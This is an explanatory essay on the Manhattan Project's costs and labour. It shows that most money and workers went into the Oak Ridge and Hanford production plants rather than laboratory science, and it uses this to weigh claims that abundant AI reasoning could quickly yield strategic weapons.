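# Industrial and scientific costs of the Manhattan Project, and what they imply about thinking and industry in making strategic weapons

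## What was the Manhattan Project, and what did it have to make?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946. It produced the device tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. It cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a summary from the think tank's study of American nuclear spending. That is about $30 billion in 2012 prices.

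The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) pointed out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that some 80% of the project's spending went on plants to make the material that explodes in the bombs. The plants were needed because nobody could simply buy or mine this material. Only about 4% of the spending went on the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer and his staff designed the bombs, although popular histories mostly focus on the physicists, above all Oppenheimer and his laboratory.

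### Fission and the two bomb materials

The nucleus of an atom holds protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. All uranium has 92 protons. In natural uranium, more than 99% of the atoms are uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7% are uranium-235, which has 143.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, in what was left. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy, a process Frisch named fission. Gosling (2010) noted in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's short history, that the Italian physicist Enrico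 Fermi had caused fission in 1934 without recognising it.

A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons. This chain reaction produces steady heat if it is controlled and an explosion if it isn't. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, written for the government in 1941, the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a pound of uranium-235 would release about two million times as much energy as burning a pound of carbon.

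Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction if enough of it is in one place, but uranium-238 cannot. The minimum amount needed is called the critical mass. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate them, and a separation plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their weight. Raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7% is called enrichment. The project did this mainly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, and electromagnetic separation, which bends beams of uranium ions in magnetic fields.

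The other bomb material, plutonium, hardly exists in nature. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley identified it as element 94 in February 1941, and Seaborg later named it. By May they had shown that its isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. Plutonium-239 forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so the common uranium isotope, which is useless as an explosive, can serve as a raw material. Making it requires a production reactor (then called a "pile"), in which a controlled chain reaction supplies the neutrons. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the irradiated uranium and extract the plutonium. Intense radiation forced operators to run the extraction plants by remote control from behind thick concrete.

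General histories call both substances fissile material. The project's uranium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. Its plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeezed the plutonium inward until it could sustain a runaway chain reaction.

What the project had to make, then, was kilograms of two substances of which laboratories in early 1942 had only traces.

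### The sites and the firms

The Manhattan Project took its name from the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army Corps of Engineers set up in New York in August 1942. A month later the Army gave command of the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose previous work included building the Pentagon. Within two days Groves moved to buy the Tennessee site his predecessor had hesitated over, and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

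Most of the work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium; Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium; and Los Alamos used both to make bombs. University laboratories had developed the methods: Columbia for gaseous diffusion, Berkeley under Ernest Lawrence for electromagnetic separation, and Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, under Compton, for reactors and plutonium chemistry. Private companies designed, built and ran most of the plants.

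| Installation | Task | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | Kellex (design), Union Carbide (operation) |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | Stone & Webster (design and construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion, a late addition that began the enrichment | H. K. Ferguson (construction) |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Trial reactor and plutonium extraction | DuPont (construction), University of Chicago (operation) |
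| Hanford | Production reactors and plutonium extraction | DuPont |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design and assembly | University of California |

The companies hesitated to join. DuPont, the chemical and explosives manufacturer, told Groves in autumn 1942 that it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and that the chances were low. It had been accused of profiteering after the First World War, and when it agreed to join, it took a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave the patents to the government. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) recounts that Kellex, a special-purpose division of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, employed nearly 3,700 people at its height in 1944. Mallinckrodt, another chemical company, purified uranium compounds.

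The project was lucky to find ore already in the United States. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of very rich Congolese ore to New York to keep it from the Germans. It stayed in a Staten Island warehouse until one of Groves's officers bought all of it in September 1942.

The Army had to build towns around the plants. Its planners first expected about 13,000 residents at Oak Ridge, but by September 1945 there were 75,000. Hanford was a sparsely populated district of farms and sheep ranches at the start of 1943, and by the summer of 1944 it held 50,000 people.

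### From $6,000 to $100 million a month

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divided the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bombs by how much the American government was willing to commit. He counted about half a year of nothing, three years of minor support and three years of major support. (By his own dates the first stretch is nearer ten months, but the proportions hold.)

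The first period ran from December 1938 to October 1939. Physicists on both sides of the Atlantic repeated the Berlin experiment, and several saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible. Henry Smyth recalled in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of August 1945, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that lobbying the government fell largely to a few émigrés around the Hungarian Leo Szilard. Szilard helped Albert Einstein write the letter that reached President Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Ten days later, the government's new Uranium Committee first met.

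The first outlay, in February 1940, was only $6,000, to buy graphite and uranium oxide for reactor experiments. Vannevar Bush, a science administrator with direct access to Roosevelt, took over the programme in June 1940 through a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee. A year later he ran it through a stronger one, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. An official review in May 1941 gave Bush no definite date for a bomb, except that it would certainly not be ready before 1945.

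British theory changed that. American committees had been thinking about a bomb that used slow neutrons, in which the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had split. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb using fast neutrons in uranium-235 would work, that about ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years. The head of the Uranium Committee filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence about the findings. By then Bush had seen them too, and on 9 October 1941 he presented them to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to build anything yet.

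Early cost estimates were far too low for uranium enrichment but about right for research. In November 1941 Compton's committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. By the end of 1945 the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had cost about $1 billion, ten to twenty times as much. In February 1942 James Conant, Bush's deputy, estimated that the civilian agency could finish its research for $10 million to $17 million, even if work on all five production methods then under study continued to the end of the year. The agency's appropriations for the bomb came to $14.6 million, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The earlier committee had provided another half a million, bringing total federal funding during the years of minor support to about $15.1 million.

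In May 1942 Conant and the programme's leading scientists could not choose among the production methods and recommended developing four of them towards full-scale plants at once. In June Bush arranged for the Army to take over engineering and construction, which, in Gosling's account, left the scientists in a supporting role. Ord dates the start of major support to September, when Groves was appointed and the project received the top priority rating for materials. On 28 December Roosevelt approved a plan with an estimated cost of $500 million.

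On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants, although nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team did so the next day, under a grandstand at the University of Chicago, at a power of half a watt.

Construction continued throughout 1943. The trial reactor at Oak Ridge started up that November, and the first Hanford reactor in September 1944. In July 1944, Los Alamos had to abandon the gun-type plutonium bomb because reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that would set it off too early. The plutonium bomb then depended entirely on implosion. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, more than six times the total the civilian committees had received for the bomb. Employment peaked in June at about 125,000. The enrichment plants did not reach useful output until the first months of 1945.

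Over the three years of major support, the United States spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times the $15 million it had spent in the three years before. For the basic physics, this roughly reflects how much less the thinking cost than the building, since plutonium, the idea of a fast-neutron bomb and the first estimates of critical mass all date from the earlier years. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because the $15 million leaves out what universities, private foundations and the British government had paid for, and some of the hardest scientific work, above all on implosion, came after 1942.

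### The question, and two words in it

President Truman (1945) announced the bomb in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, where he called the project "the greatest scientific gamble in history" and ranked the achievement of "scientific brains" above its size and cost. The government could release the physics most easily, since physicists everywhere already knew much of it, but the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering stayed secret. Wellerstein thinks the public came to see the bomb as a scientific feat partly for this reason, and partly because stories about brilliant people in a race are more entertaining than stories about large industrial plants.

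Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had long held that building a bomb was impossible without turning the whole country into a factory. After seeing Los Alamos and hearing about the rest of the project, he reportedly told his colleague Edward Teller that the Americans had done just that.

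The point matters again because of artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described a debate full of predictions that automated research will rapidly bring nanotechnology, Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around a star) and spacecraft moving at close to the speed of light. Some people make a military version of the argument, that whoever has the most capable AI could get a decisive weapon by thinking. The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case for checking such claims. If thinking became far more abundant, would strategic weapons, meaning weapons able to decide a war or coerce a state, still have to wait for large physical industry?

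"Science" here means the theory, experiments and design work done in laboratories. In the project's accounts, that is roughly Los Alamos plus the separate line for research and development, which together make up about 8% of the total cost. "Industry" means building and running plants, along with the materials, electricity and labour they use.

Neither word means exactly the same as "thinking". The Kellex engineers who designed K-25 and its pumps and barriers were doing cognitive labour, which covers planning and management as well as research, but their salaries are presumably included in the plant's $512 million. Ord divides the work differently, into "insight", where a few highly talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and less skilled labour produce steady progress. He adds that prices understate insight, because scientists were cheap to hire but very few were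 available.

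## Where did the money and the labour go?

Most of the money went into plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and most of the labour went into building them. The best figures come from the accounts in Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World, 1939-1946* (1962), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947. Brookings and Wellerstein both took their cost tables from this book. The accounts split each of their eleven main lines into "plant" and "operations", roughly the cost of building something and the cost of running it.

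| Line in the accounts | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Part booked as plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 512.2 | 27.1% | 89% |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic separation) | 477.6 | 25.3% | 63% |
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | 15.7 | 0.8% | 68% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156.0 | 8.3% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories (X-10) | 26.9 | 1.4% | 44% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% | 87% |
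| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5.5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% | 59% |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **73%** |

"Special operating materials" were mostly uranium, along with highly refined graphite and fluorine. The heavy water plants, one in Canada and three in the United States, were a backup, since heavy water could have slowed the neutrons in Hanford's reactors if graphite had failed. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the plants.

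The three enrichment plants, Hanford, and the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge cost $1,552 million, or 82% of the total. Adding special materials and heavy water brings the share spent on making bomb material to 89%. The Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities cost more than Los Alamos and the research and development line combined.

Of the two big enrichment plants, K-25 was very expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, at least up to the end of 1945. Y-12 needed large crews to tend its equipment, so operations made up more than a third of its cost. Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that the planners had expected Y-12 to need 2,500 workers and that the payroll eventually passed 24,000. Isegoria's blog post *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) reprints the passage.

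Wellerstein takes the 73% booked as plant as a sign that the United States was building a system for producing weapons, not just three bombs. This makes it hard to put a figure on the cost of a bomb. Brookings divided the spending up to August 1945 by the four devices it counted and got $5 billion each in 1996 prices, or about $440 million in wartime money. But the government had already paid for the plants, so each further bomb would have lowered the average. Nobody at the time really tracked what one more bomb would cost, according to Wellerstein, and the surviving accounts make it hard to work out.

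### How much of the spending was science?

Los Alamos accounts for 3.9% of the total. Adding the research and development line gives 7.6%, the basis for the 8% figure that Ord and others use. Clinton Laboratories could also count, since it was a research site as well as a trial plant for Hanford. Including it brings the share to 9.0%.

Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant", so the categories behind these figures are unclear. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off costs, such as large purchases of materials, while "operations" covers wages, electricity and other daily expenses. If he is right, half of the Los Alamos money went on setting up the laboratory, and running it, including physicists' salaries, cost $36.9 million, or 2% of the project's total.

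The research and development line is odder, because the accounts book 91% of it as plant, whereas research spending usually goes largely to salaries and supplies. The bookkeepers can hardly have meant buildings alone. Perhaps they counted the research needed to design a plant as part of the plant's cost. If so, the 73% overstates construction, but only slightly, since moving the research line out of the plant column lowers the figure to 70%.

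A more serious problem is that the production costs may include some research. Groves's memoir breaks down the cost of Y-12 up to the end of 1946 into $304 million for construction, $204 million for operation, $20 million for research and $6 million for engineering. Research was therefore about 4% of the cost of Y-12, or 5% with engineering included.

It isn't clear whether the accounts list that $20 million under Y-12 or under the general research line. If all of it is under Y-12, and if K-25, S-50 and Hanford spent the same proportion on research and engineering and recorded it the same way, the science share of the whole project would rise from 9% to between 12% and 13%. K-25 may well have needed proportionately more research than Y-12, because its porous barriers were hard to develop. But even if the proportion at every plant were twice as high, science would come to only about 16%.

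The accounts also leave out things the project borrowed. Y-12's magnets needed enormous amounts of metal to carry electric current, and the war had made copper scarce, so the Treasury lent the project silver. Groves valued it at more than $300 million, and buying it would have added about 16% to the bill. The project later returned the silver, and Groves put the loss at 0.035%, or about $105,000.

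### Why $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion both circulate

The two totals cover spending up to different dates. Hewlett and Anderson also printed the Army's spending month by month, and Groves's biographer Stan Norris copied the figures into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The project had spent $1,755 million by the end of August 1945, $1,910 million by the end of that year, and $2,191 million by the end of 1946, when the Army handed over to the Atomic Energy Commission.

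So the $2.2 billion includes sixteen months of postwar spending, although Gosling gives it as the amount spent by the end of the war. The monthly figures also total $21 million more than the table of sites for the same period. They include an initial $15 million for the earlier civilian research, which may explain most of the gap.

Ord gives a third total, $1.83 billion to the end of August 1945. It includes $76 million for Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified B-29 bombers to carry the bombs and trained their crews. Ord seems to have mistaken 1996 dollars for wartime dollars. Brookings gives the same $76 million on a page that states its figures in 1996 dollars, and Wellerstein also describes it that way. In wartime money it would be around $7 million, making the air force share of the cost well under 1% instead of the 4% in Ord's table. The corrected total is about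 $1.76 billion.

The monthly figures also show how early the government had to commit itself. Spending averaged $78 million a month in 1944 and peaked at $111 million in August, the only month above $100 million. By the end of December 1944, more than six months before the first test of a bomb, the project had spent $1.3 billion, about three quarters of what it would spend before the war ended.

### Half a million hires

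In October 1942 several scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago told Groves that they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. Groves thought the proposal absurd, and noted in his memoir, in a passage reprinted by Isegoria, that the plant's construction force peaked at 45,000.

The number of people working for contractors across the project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the Army set up the Manhattan District. This excludes several thousand military personnel. According to the District's own history of its personnel, the construction force peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell to 46,726 by the end of that year. The plants were still hiring operators in the following months, and the operating and research staff reached 68,928 in May 1945. Los Alamos accounts for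 only a couple of thousand people at most on the District's employment chart.

Ord used the same chart to estimate the total labour at about 220,000 person-years, two thirds of it in construction. The District's record of strikes allows a rough check. It lists 51 stoppages on construction sites up to the end of 1946 and gives the time lost as 374,867 working hours, or 0.1% of potential working time. That implies about 375 million hours of construction work, or a little over 140,000 person-years at 50 hours a week, which is close to two thirds of Ord's total.

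The project hired far more people than it employed at its peak. Another of the District's charts, which runs to the end of 1946, shows about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures by Wellerstein's reading. Many of those who left were construction workers who had finished their work, but many others left before the work was done. An average of 20% of construction workers at Hanford left each month, compared with 17% of construction workers at Oak Ridge and 6.6% of the operating staff there.

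A construction force of 45,000 that loses 20% of its workers each month must hire 9,000 people a month to stay the same size. Hanford hired more than 9,000 in the month ending 20 December 1943, when its force was still growing.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26% gave illness as the reason, 19% were moving elsewhere and 14% had found another job. Another 13% blamed working conditions and 7% living conditions. Only 2% complained about wages. About three quarters of the dismissals were for chronic absence.

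Pay mattered more than that 2% suggests. Hanford's construction crews worked 58 hours a week until August 1943, when DuPont cut the week to 48 hours against Groves's advice. Turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other trades the project badly needed, because the shorter week cut their take-home pay. In September Groves ordered DuPont to raise the week to 54 hours, after which turnover fell and recruiting picked up.

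Recruiters had to compete with shipyards and aircraft factories for workers without telling them what the work was for. The District made up for this with government priority. In many places, the federal employment service had to offer workers to the project before offering them to anyone else. When Hanford and Oak Ridge were short of 2,500 electricians in the summer of 1944, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged for other employers to lend theirs for ninety days. The government went further for machinists and toolmakers and made employers release them, even when the employers objected that they had urgent war work of their own.

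Wellerstein estimated that the project had made about 485,000 hires by August 1945, and rounded this to half a million people. He assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, a rate he chose because it reproduces the known total of hires. He also counted each hire as a different person, so somebody who quit Hanford and came back, or who helped build K-25 and then took a job operating it, could be counted twice. The number of hires is therefore more certain than the number of people, which must have been somewhat lower.

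None of these figures covers the people who worked for suppliers. Dividing the money spent by the end of August 1945 by Ord's 220,000 person-years gives about $8,000 for each year of work. Few workers can have earned close to that, since the District needed approval from Groves and the Under Secretary of War for any salary above $9,000 and reserved such salaries for top professionals and executives. Most of the money must have gone on materials, equipment and services from outside firms, whose employees the District did not count. In an overview essay on the project, Wellerstein suspects that the people involved through subcontractors outnumbered the 125,000 on the direct payroll.

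### A small part of the war

The Manhattan Project was not especially expensive by the standards of American war spending. The United States spent about $296 billion on the Second World War, and Ord estimates that the bomb cost as much as nine days of that spending. Tanks cost $5.7 billion, about three times as much as the bomb, and clothing cost nearly as much as tanks. The bomb was not even the most expensive single weapon, since the B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion to develop and produce. In 1944, its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of American GDP, and at its peak it employed about one in five hundred working Americans.

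Those percentages make the project look easier than it was. A country can find 0.4% of its GDP much more easily than it can find 2,500 electricians already busy with other war work. Wellerstein reports an estimate that in 1943 the project used more than half of the Army's construction labour. The United States could absorb this because its war economy was large. A poorer country trying to build the same plants would have had to give up a far bigger share of its war effort.

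### Why the public heard a story about physics

In his statement on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman put the project's cost at two billion dollars and mentioned its large plants, but the government did not tell the public what went on inside them.

Groves commissioned Smyth's official history, soon known as the *Smyth Report* (1945), partly as a security measure. Scientists returning to their universities after the war were bound to talk. A published account would show them what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went beyond it. The report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wrote in the foreword that military security prevented anyone from telling the full story yet, but that the public could have the basic science and the administrative history.

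Drawing on work by the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, Wellerstein argues that this rule determined what kind of book it would be. The physics was the part least worth keeping secret, so it took up much of the text. Smyth explained the principles of enrichment and plutonium production, so readers knew that the plants existed and roughly what they were for. They learned much less about how engineers had made the plants work, although most of the money had gone into doing that.

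Smyth was a physicist, and the scientists who wrote the first histories had reasons to prefer this version. Wellerstein notes that they wanted support for basic research and naturally saw the past as physicists. They traced the bomb from the discovery of X-rays in 1895 through a series of later discoveries. A historian of technology might start instead with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government corporation whose dams powered Oak Ridge, and treat the bomb as another large public works project. Oppenheimer was already uneasy about the physicists' version in 1945, when he told Congress that scientists alone could not have made a bomb. In the same testimony, he deplored his colleagues' habit, and his own, of pretending "that with our own hands we actually did this job".

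## Why did a few kilograms of material need so much plant?

The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, about 80% of it uranium-235, according to Pitt's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, written for chemical engineers. Uranium is so dense that this amount would fill less than four litres. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a review of the history, says nobody tested the uranium bomb before using it because there was no more uranium available. People in Knoxville, the nearest city, saw trainload after trainload of building materials go to Oak Ridge and nothing come out. A local history from Y-12 explains that the product left in a container as small as a briefcase.

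The difficulty at Oak Ridge was separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, not obtaining ore. The bomb's uranium contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235. Seven tonnes of natural uranium, which one lorry could carry, contain that much.

### A difference of three units in 238

The two uranium isotopes are chemically alike because both have 92 electrons in practically the same arrangement. Smyth noted that isotopes can have tiny chemical differences, which chemists used to make heavy water. But these differences shrink as atoms get heavier, and Smyth saw little chance of using them to separate uranium.

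That leaves mass, and a uranium-238 atom is only about 1.3% heavier than a uranium-235 atom. Gaseous diffusion relies on an even smaller difference, because the only suitable gas was uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom is bonded to six fluorine atoms. The fluorine adds the same mass to both kinds of molecule, bringing them to 349 and 352 atomic mass units, so the difference shrinks to 0.85%.

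At a given temperature the lighter molecules move slightly faster, and so pass through a porous barrier slightly more often. Speed depends on the square root of mass, which halves the advantage again. The best possible gain from one pass is

√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

or 0.43%. Smyth gave another way to picture how small this is: more than 49% of the light molecules are no faster than the slower half of the heavy ones.

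The gain applies to the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. In natural uranium that ratio is about 1 to 140, and in uranium enriched to 90% it is 9 to 1, so the plant has to multiply it by 1,260. Each stage multiplies it by 1.0043 at best, and the gains compound like interest. The number of stages is therefore

ln 1,260 ÷ ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,670

No real plant could work with so few stages, because the 0.43% gain holds only if a tiny fraction of the gas goes through each barrier, which would leave almost nothing to collect. According to Smyth's chapter on gaseous diffusion, the best arrangement lets half the gas through to the next stage and sends the other half back to the previous one. That lowers the theoretical gain to 0.3%. Flaws in the barrier and imperfect mixing lower it further, and the first experiment on uranium hexafluoride at Columbia achieved only 0.14%.

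| Gain per stage | Conditions | Stages needed from 0.7% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | Almost none of the gas passes each barrier | about 1,670 |
| 0.30% | Half the gas passes a perfect barrier | about 2,400 |
| 0.14% | Columbia's first experiment | about 5,100 |

Smyth reckoned on roughly 4,000 stages to reach 99%, which implies a gain of about 0.24% per stage.

### K-25: the same gas, thousands of times

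Half the gas goes back at every stage, so most of it circulates many times before any reaches the top. Smyth wrote that the first-stage barriers might have to pass 100,000 times the volume of gas that came out as product. The flow falls quickly in the higher stages, where there is less unwanted uranium-238 to carry along.

The gas also loses pressure with each pass, so pumps have to compress it again before the next barrier. Compression heats the gas, so every stage needs a cooler too. Because each pass gained only a fraction of a percent, the plant needed a U-shaped building half a mile long and 1,000 feet wide. Atomic Archive's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building, Oak Ridge, Tennessee* describes the product as minute amounts measured in grams.

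The Manhattan District's history of the plant lists 7.5 million square feet of barrier, or about 170 acres, in a building that covered 60 acres. It also lists 8,700 pumps, 100 miles of process piping, 130,000 instruments and half a million valves. These totals include K-27, an extension that the District authorised only in March 1945, but it had only 540 of the roughly 3,500 stages.

The gas made the plant harder to build. Uranium hexafluoride attacks nearly all ordinary construction materials, and it reacts with moisture in the air to form a solid that clogs the barrier. With so much surface inside the plant, even slow corrosion would have used up the enriched uranium before it reached the top, so the engineers had to specify corrosion rates lower than that of stainless steel in air. In a special building, workers treated much of the equipment with fluorine gas to give it a protective coating,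 and a single fingerprint on an inside surface was enough to fail inspection. Since the gas was below atmospheric pressure, any leak would draw air in, so the builders enclosed the whole process system in specially dried air. Water was too dangerous as a coolant because it would react with the gas if it leaked in. The plant instead used 200,000 gallons of a purpose-made fluorine compound worth about $20 million, more than the entire S-50 plant cost.

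At the peak, more than 25,000 people were building K-25, and the operating workforce later reached about 11,000. The planners expected the plant to draw 193 megawatts. They built a 238-megawatt coal-fired power station beside it because they predicted that the plant would stop and lose several days of production if the power failed for more than a small fraction of a second.

The plan in December 1942 was for 4,600 stages to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90% enrichment. In August 1943 Groves settled for 36.6% and left the rest of the enrichment to Y-12. Gosling explains that this removed the upper part of the plant, which was the most troublesome, at a time when nobody could yet make a satisfactory barrier. K-25 as built had 2,892 stages, 2,622 of them above the point where the uranium entered. Going from 0.7% to 36.6% multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about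 80, so each of those 2,622 stages raised the ratio by only about 0.17% on average.

The barrier remained the main limit on K-25 for most of the war. The plant began production section by section in March 1945, leaving about four months for its output to pass through Y-12 and into the bomb.

### Y-12: a thousand small machines

Electromagnetic separation has the opposite weakness. A single pass separates the isotopes very well but handles hardly any uranium.

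The machine, which Lawrence's laboratory named the calutron, vaporises a uranium compound and gives the uranium atoms an electric charge, making them ions. An electric field shoots the ions into a vacuum tank between the poles of a magnet, which bends their path into a semicircle. The heavier uranium-238 ions follow a slightly wider curve, so the two isotopes land in different pockets. Two passes enriched the uranium enough for a bomb, the first through large "Alpha" machines and the second through smaller "Beta" machines.

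In electromagnetic separation, the amount of uranium-235 collected depends on the strength of the beam. Smyth's chapter on the method gives the rule of thumb that a beam of one microampere, a millionth of an ampere, collects about a microgram in a 16-hour day. The laboratory instrument physicists had used before then collected even less. Collecting a gram a day therefore takes about a million times as much current, which is only possible by strengthening the beams and building more machines. Smyth observed that if one unit could separate 10 milligrams a day, 100 million units could separate a ton a day. After the first successful trials, nobody doubted that the method worked, but it was still unclear whether it would be quick and cheap enough.

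Early plans called for 2,000 ion sources and collectors, each producing 50 milligrams of uranium-235 a day, for a total of 100 grams. At 100 grams a day, the plant would have taken about 17 months to produce the material in the Hiroshima bomb. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates, and Groves agreed to double the size of the complex. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Y-12 Plant* puts the final number of calutrons at more than 1,000. They were arranged in groups called racetracks. Each of the first Alpha racetracks held 96 tanks and measured 122 feet by 77.

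Early output was tiny. The first racetrack broke down in late 1943 when rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited its magnets. By the end of February 1944, the second had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%, which contained about 24 grams of uranium-235. Gosling reports that nine Alpha and three Beta racetracks were running the following winter, but they still produced less than their designers had intended.

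Much of the labour went into chemistry. According to Pitt, about 90% of the uranium loaded into a calutron never became part of the beam and ended up as residue on the equipment. Crews scraped the vessels and washed them with acid every ten days to recover it. A thousand people worked in the chemical plant. In the second stage, recovery mattered as much as separation because the residue was uranium that the first stage had already enriched.

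About 10,000 young women ran the calutrons during the war without knowing what they were making, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. In test runs, the mostly female crews produced more than the physicists had on the same machines.

The Treasury lent 14,700 American tons (about 13,300 tonnes) of silver for Y-12's magnets, according to Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*. The silver left the Treasury's vaults between October 1942 and September 1944, according to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*. About half of the Alpha buildings and two of the Beta buildings had silver windings.

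Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) traces the silver from the vault at West Point to a factory in New Jersey, which made it into coils. The coils went by guarded train to Wisconsin, where workers built them into magnets, and the magnets then went to Tennessee. The silver would have made a solid cube 35 feet on each side. Groves had workers scrub everything it had touched so that no shavings were lost. The last bars went back to the Treasury in 1970.

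The silver is an example of the resources the project could draw on. Borrowing it cost almost nothing in the end, but only a country with that much bullion in store, and no other urgent use for it, could have substituted silver for scarce copper.

### S-50: cheap to build, greedy for steam

S-50 did only the first small part of the enrichment. Its method, liquid thermal diffusion, came from Philip Abelson at the Naval Research Laboratory. Hot and cold surfaces inside a tall column made the uranium hexafluoride circulate, and the two isotopes separated slightly as it circulated.

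The project had rejected thermal diffusion as the sole method of enriching uranium to bomb grade. Pitt reports estimates of 18 months to build the plant and another 600 days before more than 2,000 columns, connected in sequence, would stabilize and deliver bomb-grade uranium. The second delay affects every plant with many stages, because each stage has to fill with uranium of the right enrichment before the operators can draw anything off at the top.

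In 1944 the project found a better use for the columns, which was to run them in parallel so that they all performed the same small first step of enrichment. Pitt gives the aim as 1.4% uranium-235, twice the natural share. A calutron beam carries a fixed number of atoms, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed roughly doubles the amount the calutron collects in a day. H. K. Ferguson built the plant in four months and ran it through a subsidiary.

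S-50's output was limited because it drew its steam from the K-25 power station, which had less to spare as K-25 started up. By 1945 the three plants worked in sequence, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12. The government tore S-50 down after the war because K-25's gaseous diffusion process did the same work far more efficiently.

### Hanford: making an element and dissolving it out

Hanford used natural, unenriched uranium. Workers shaped the metal into short cylinders called slugs, sealed them in aluminium cans and loaded them into tubes running through a block of graphite. Once neutrons had turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, the operators pushed the slugs out and left them while the most intense radioactivity decayed, at first for 35 days and later for 60. The slugs then went to the separation plants, which extracted the plutonium in a series of chemical steps.

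The Manhattan District's history of Hanford rates each of the three reactors at 250 megawatts of heat, which the plant had no use for. Water from the Columbia River carried the heat away, which is why the site had pumping stations, filter plants and reservoirs on the scale of a city's.

Making plutonium in a reactor unavoidably produces heat. Each fission releases about two neutrons, and one has to cause the next fission, so at most about one is left to make a plutonium atom. Making a gram of plutonium therefore requires fissioning at least about a gram of uranium, which releases about a megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a 250-megawatt reactor can make at most about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium a day. Better engineering could make the reactor more compact or the cooling cheaper, but the plant would still have to remove the same amount of heat.

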